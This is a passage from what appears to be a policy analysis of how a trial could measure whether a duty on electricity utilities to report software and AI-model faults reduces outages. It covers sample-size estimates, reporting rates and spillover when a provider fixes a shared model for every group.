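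Those judgements would be expensive but necessary. Suppose software contributes to 2% of outages and the duty halves the number of those outages, so total outages fall by 1%. With equal numbers of customers in the two groups and independent outages, researchers would need about 311,000 outages to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. If engineers identified which outages involved software, researchers would need only about 74 of those, though finding them would mean examining roughly 4,900 outages. A real trial would need more, because storms cause outages in clusters and utilities differ from one another.

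The same data would show how many hazardous events occurred and what share of them staff reported. If the engineers found 80 hazardous events at a utility and staff had reported 48 of them, the share reported would be 60%. The regulator could then see whether reports rose because there were more events or because staff were more willing to report them. The regulator should also record the hours staff spent on reports and how many reports led to a repair.

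Two problems would remain. Four years might be too short to see the full benefit, because trust takes time to develop, as the freight railway's short trial suggests. And if a utility in group A reported a fault in a shared AI model, the provider might repair it for groups B and C as well. The duty would then look less effective than it was, because the utilities without it would improve too. Researchers could partly allow for this by recording which utilities use each product and when each fault was repaired. If a fault disappeared from all three groups within days of a report from group A, that would be evidence in the duty's favour, even though the difference between the groups had not changed.
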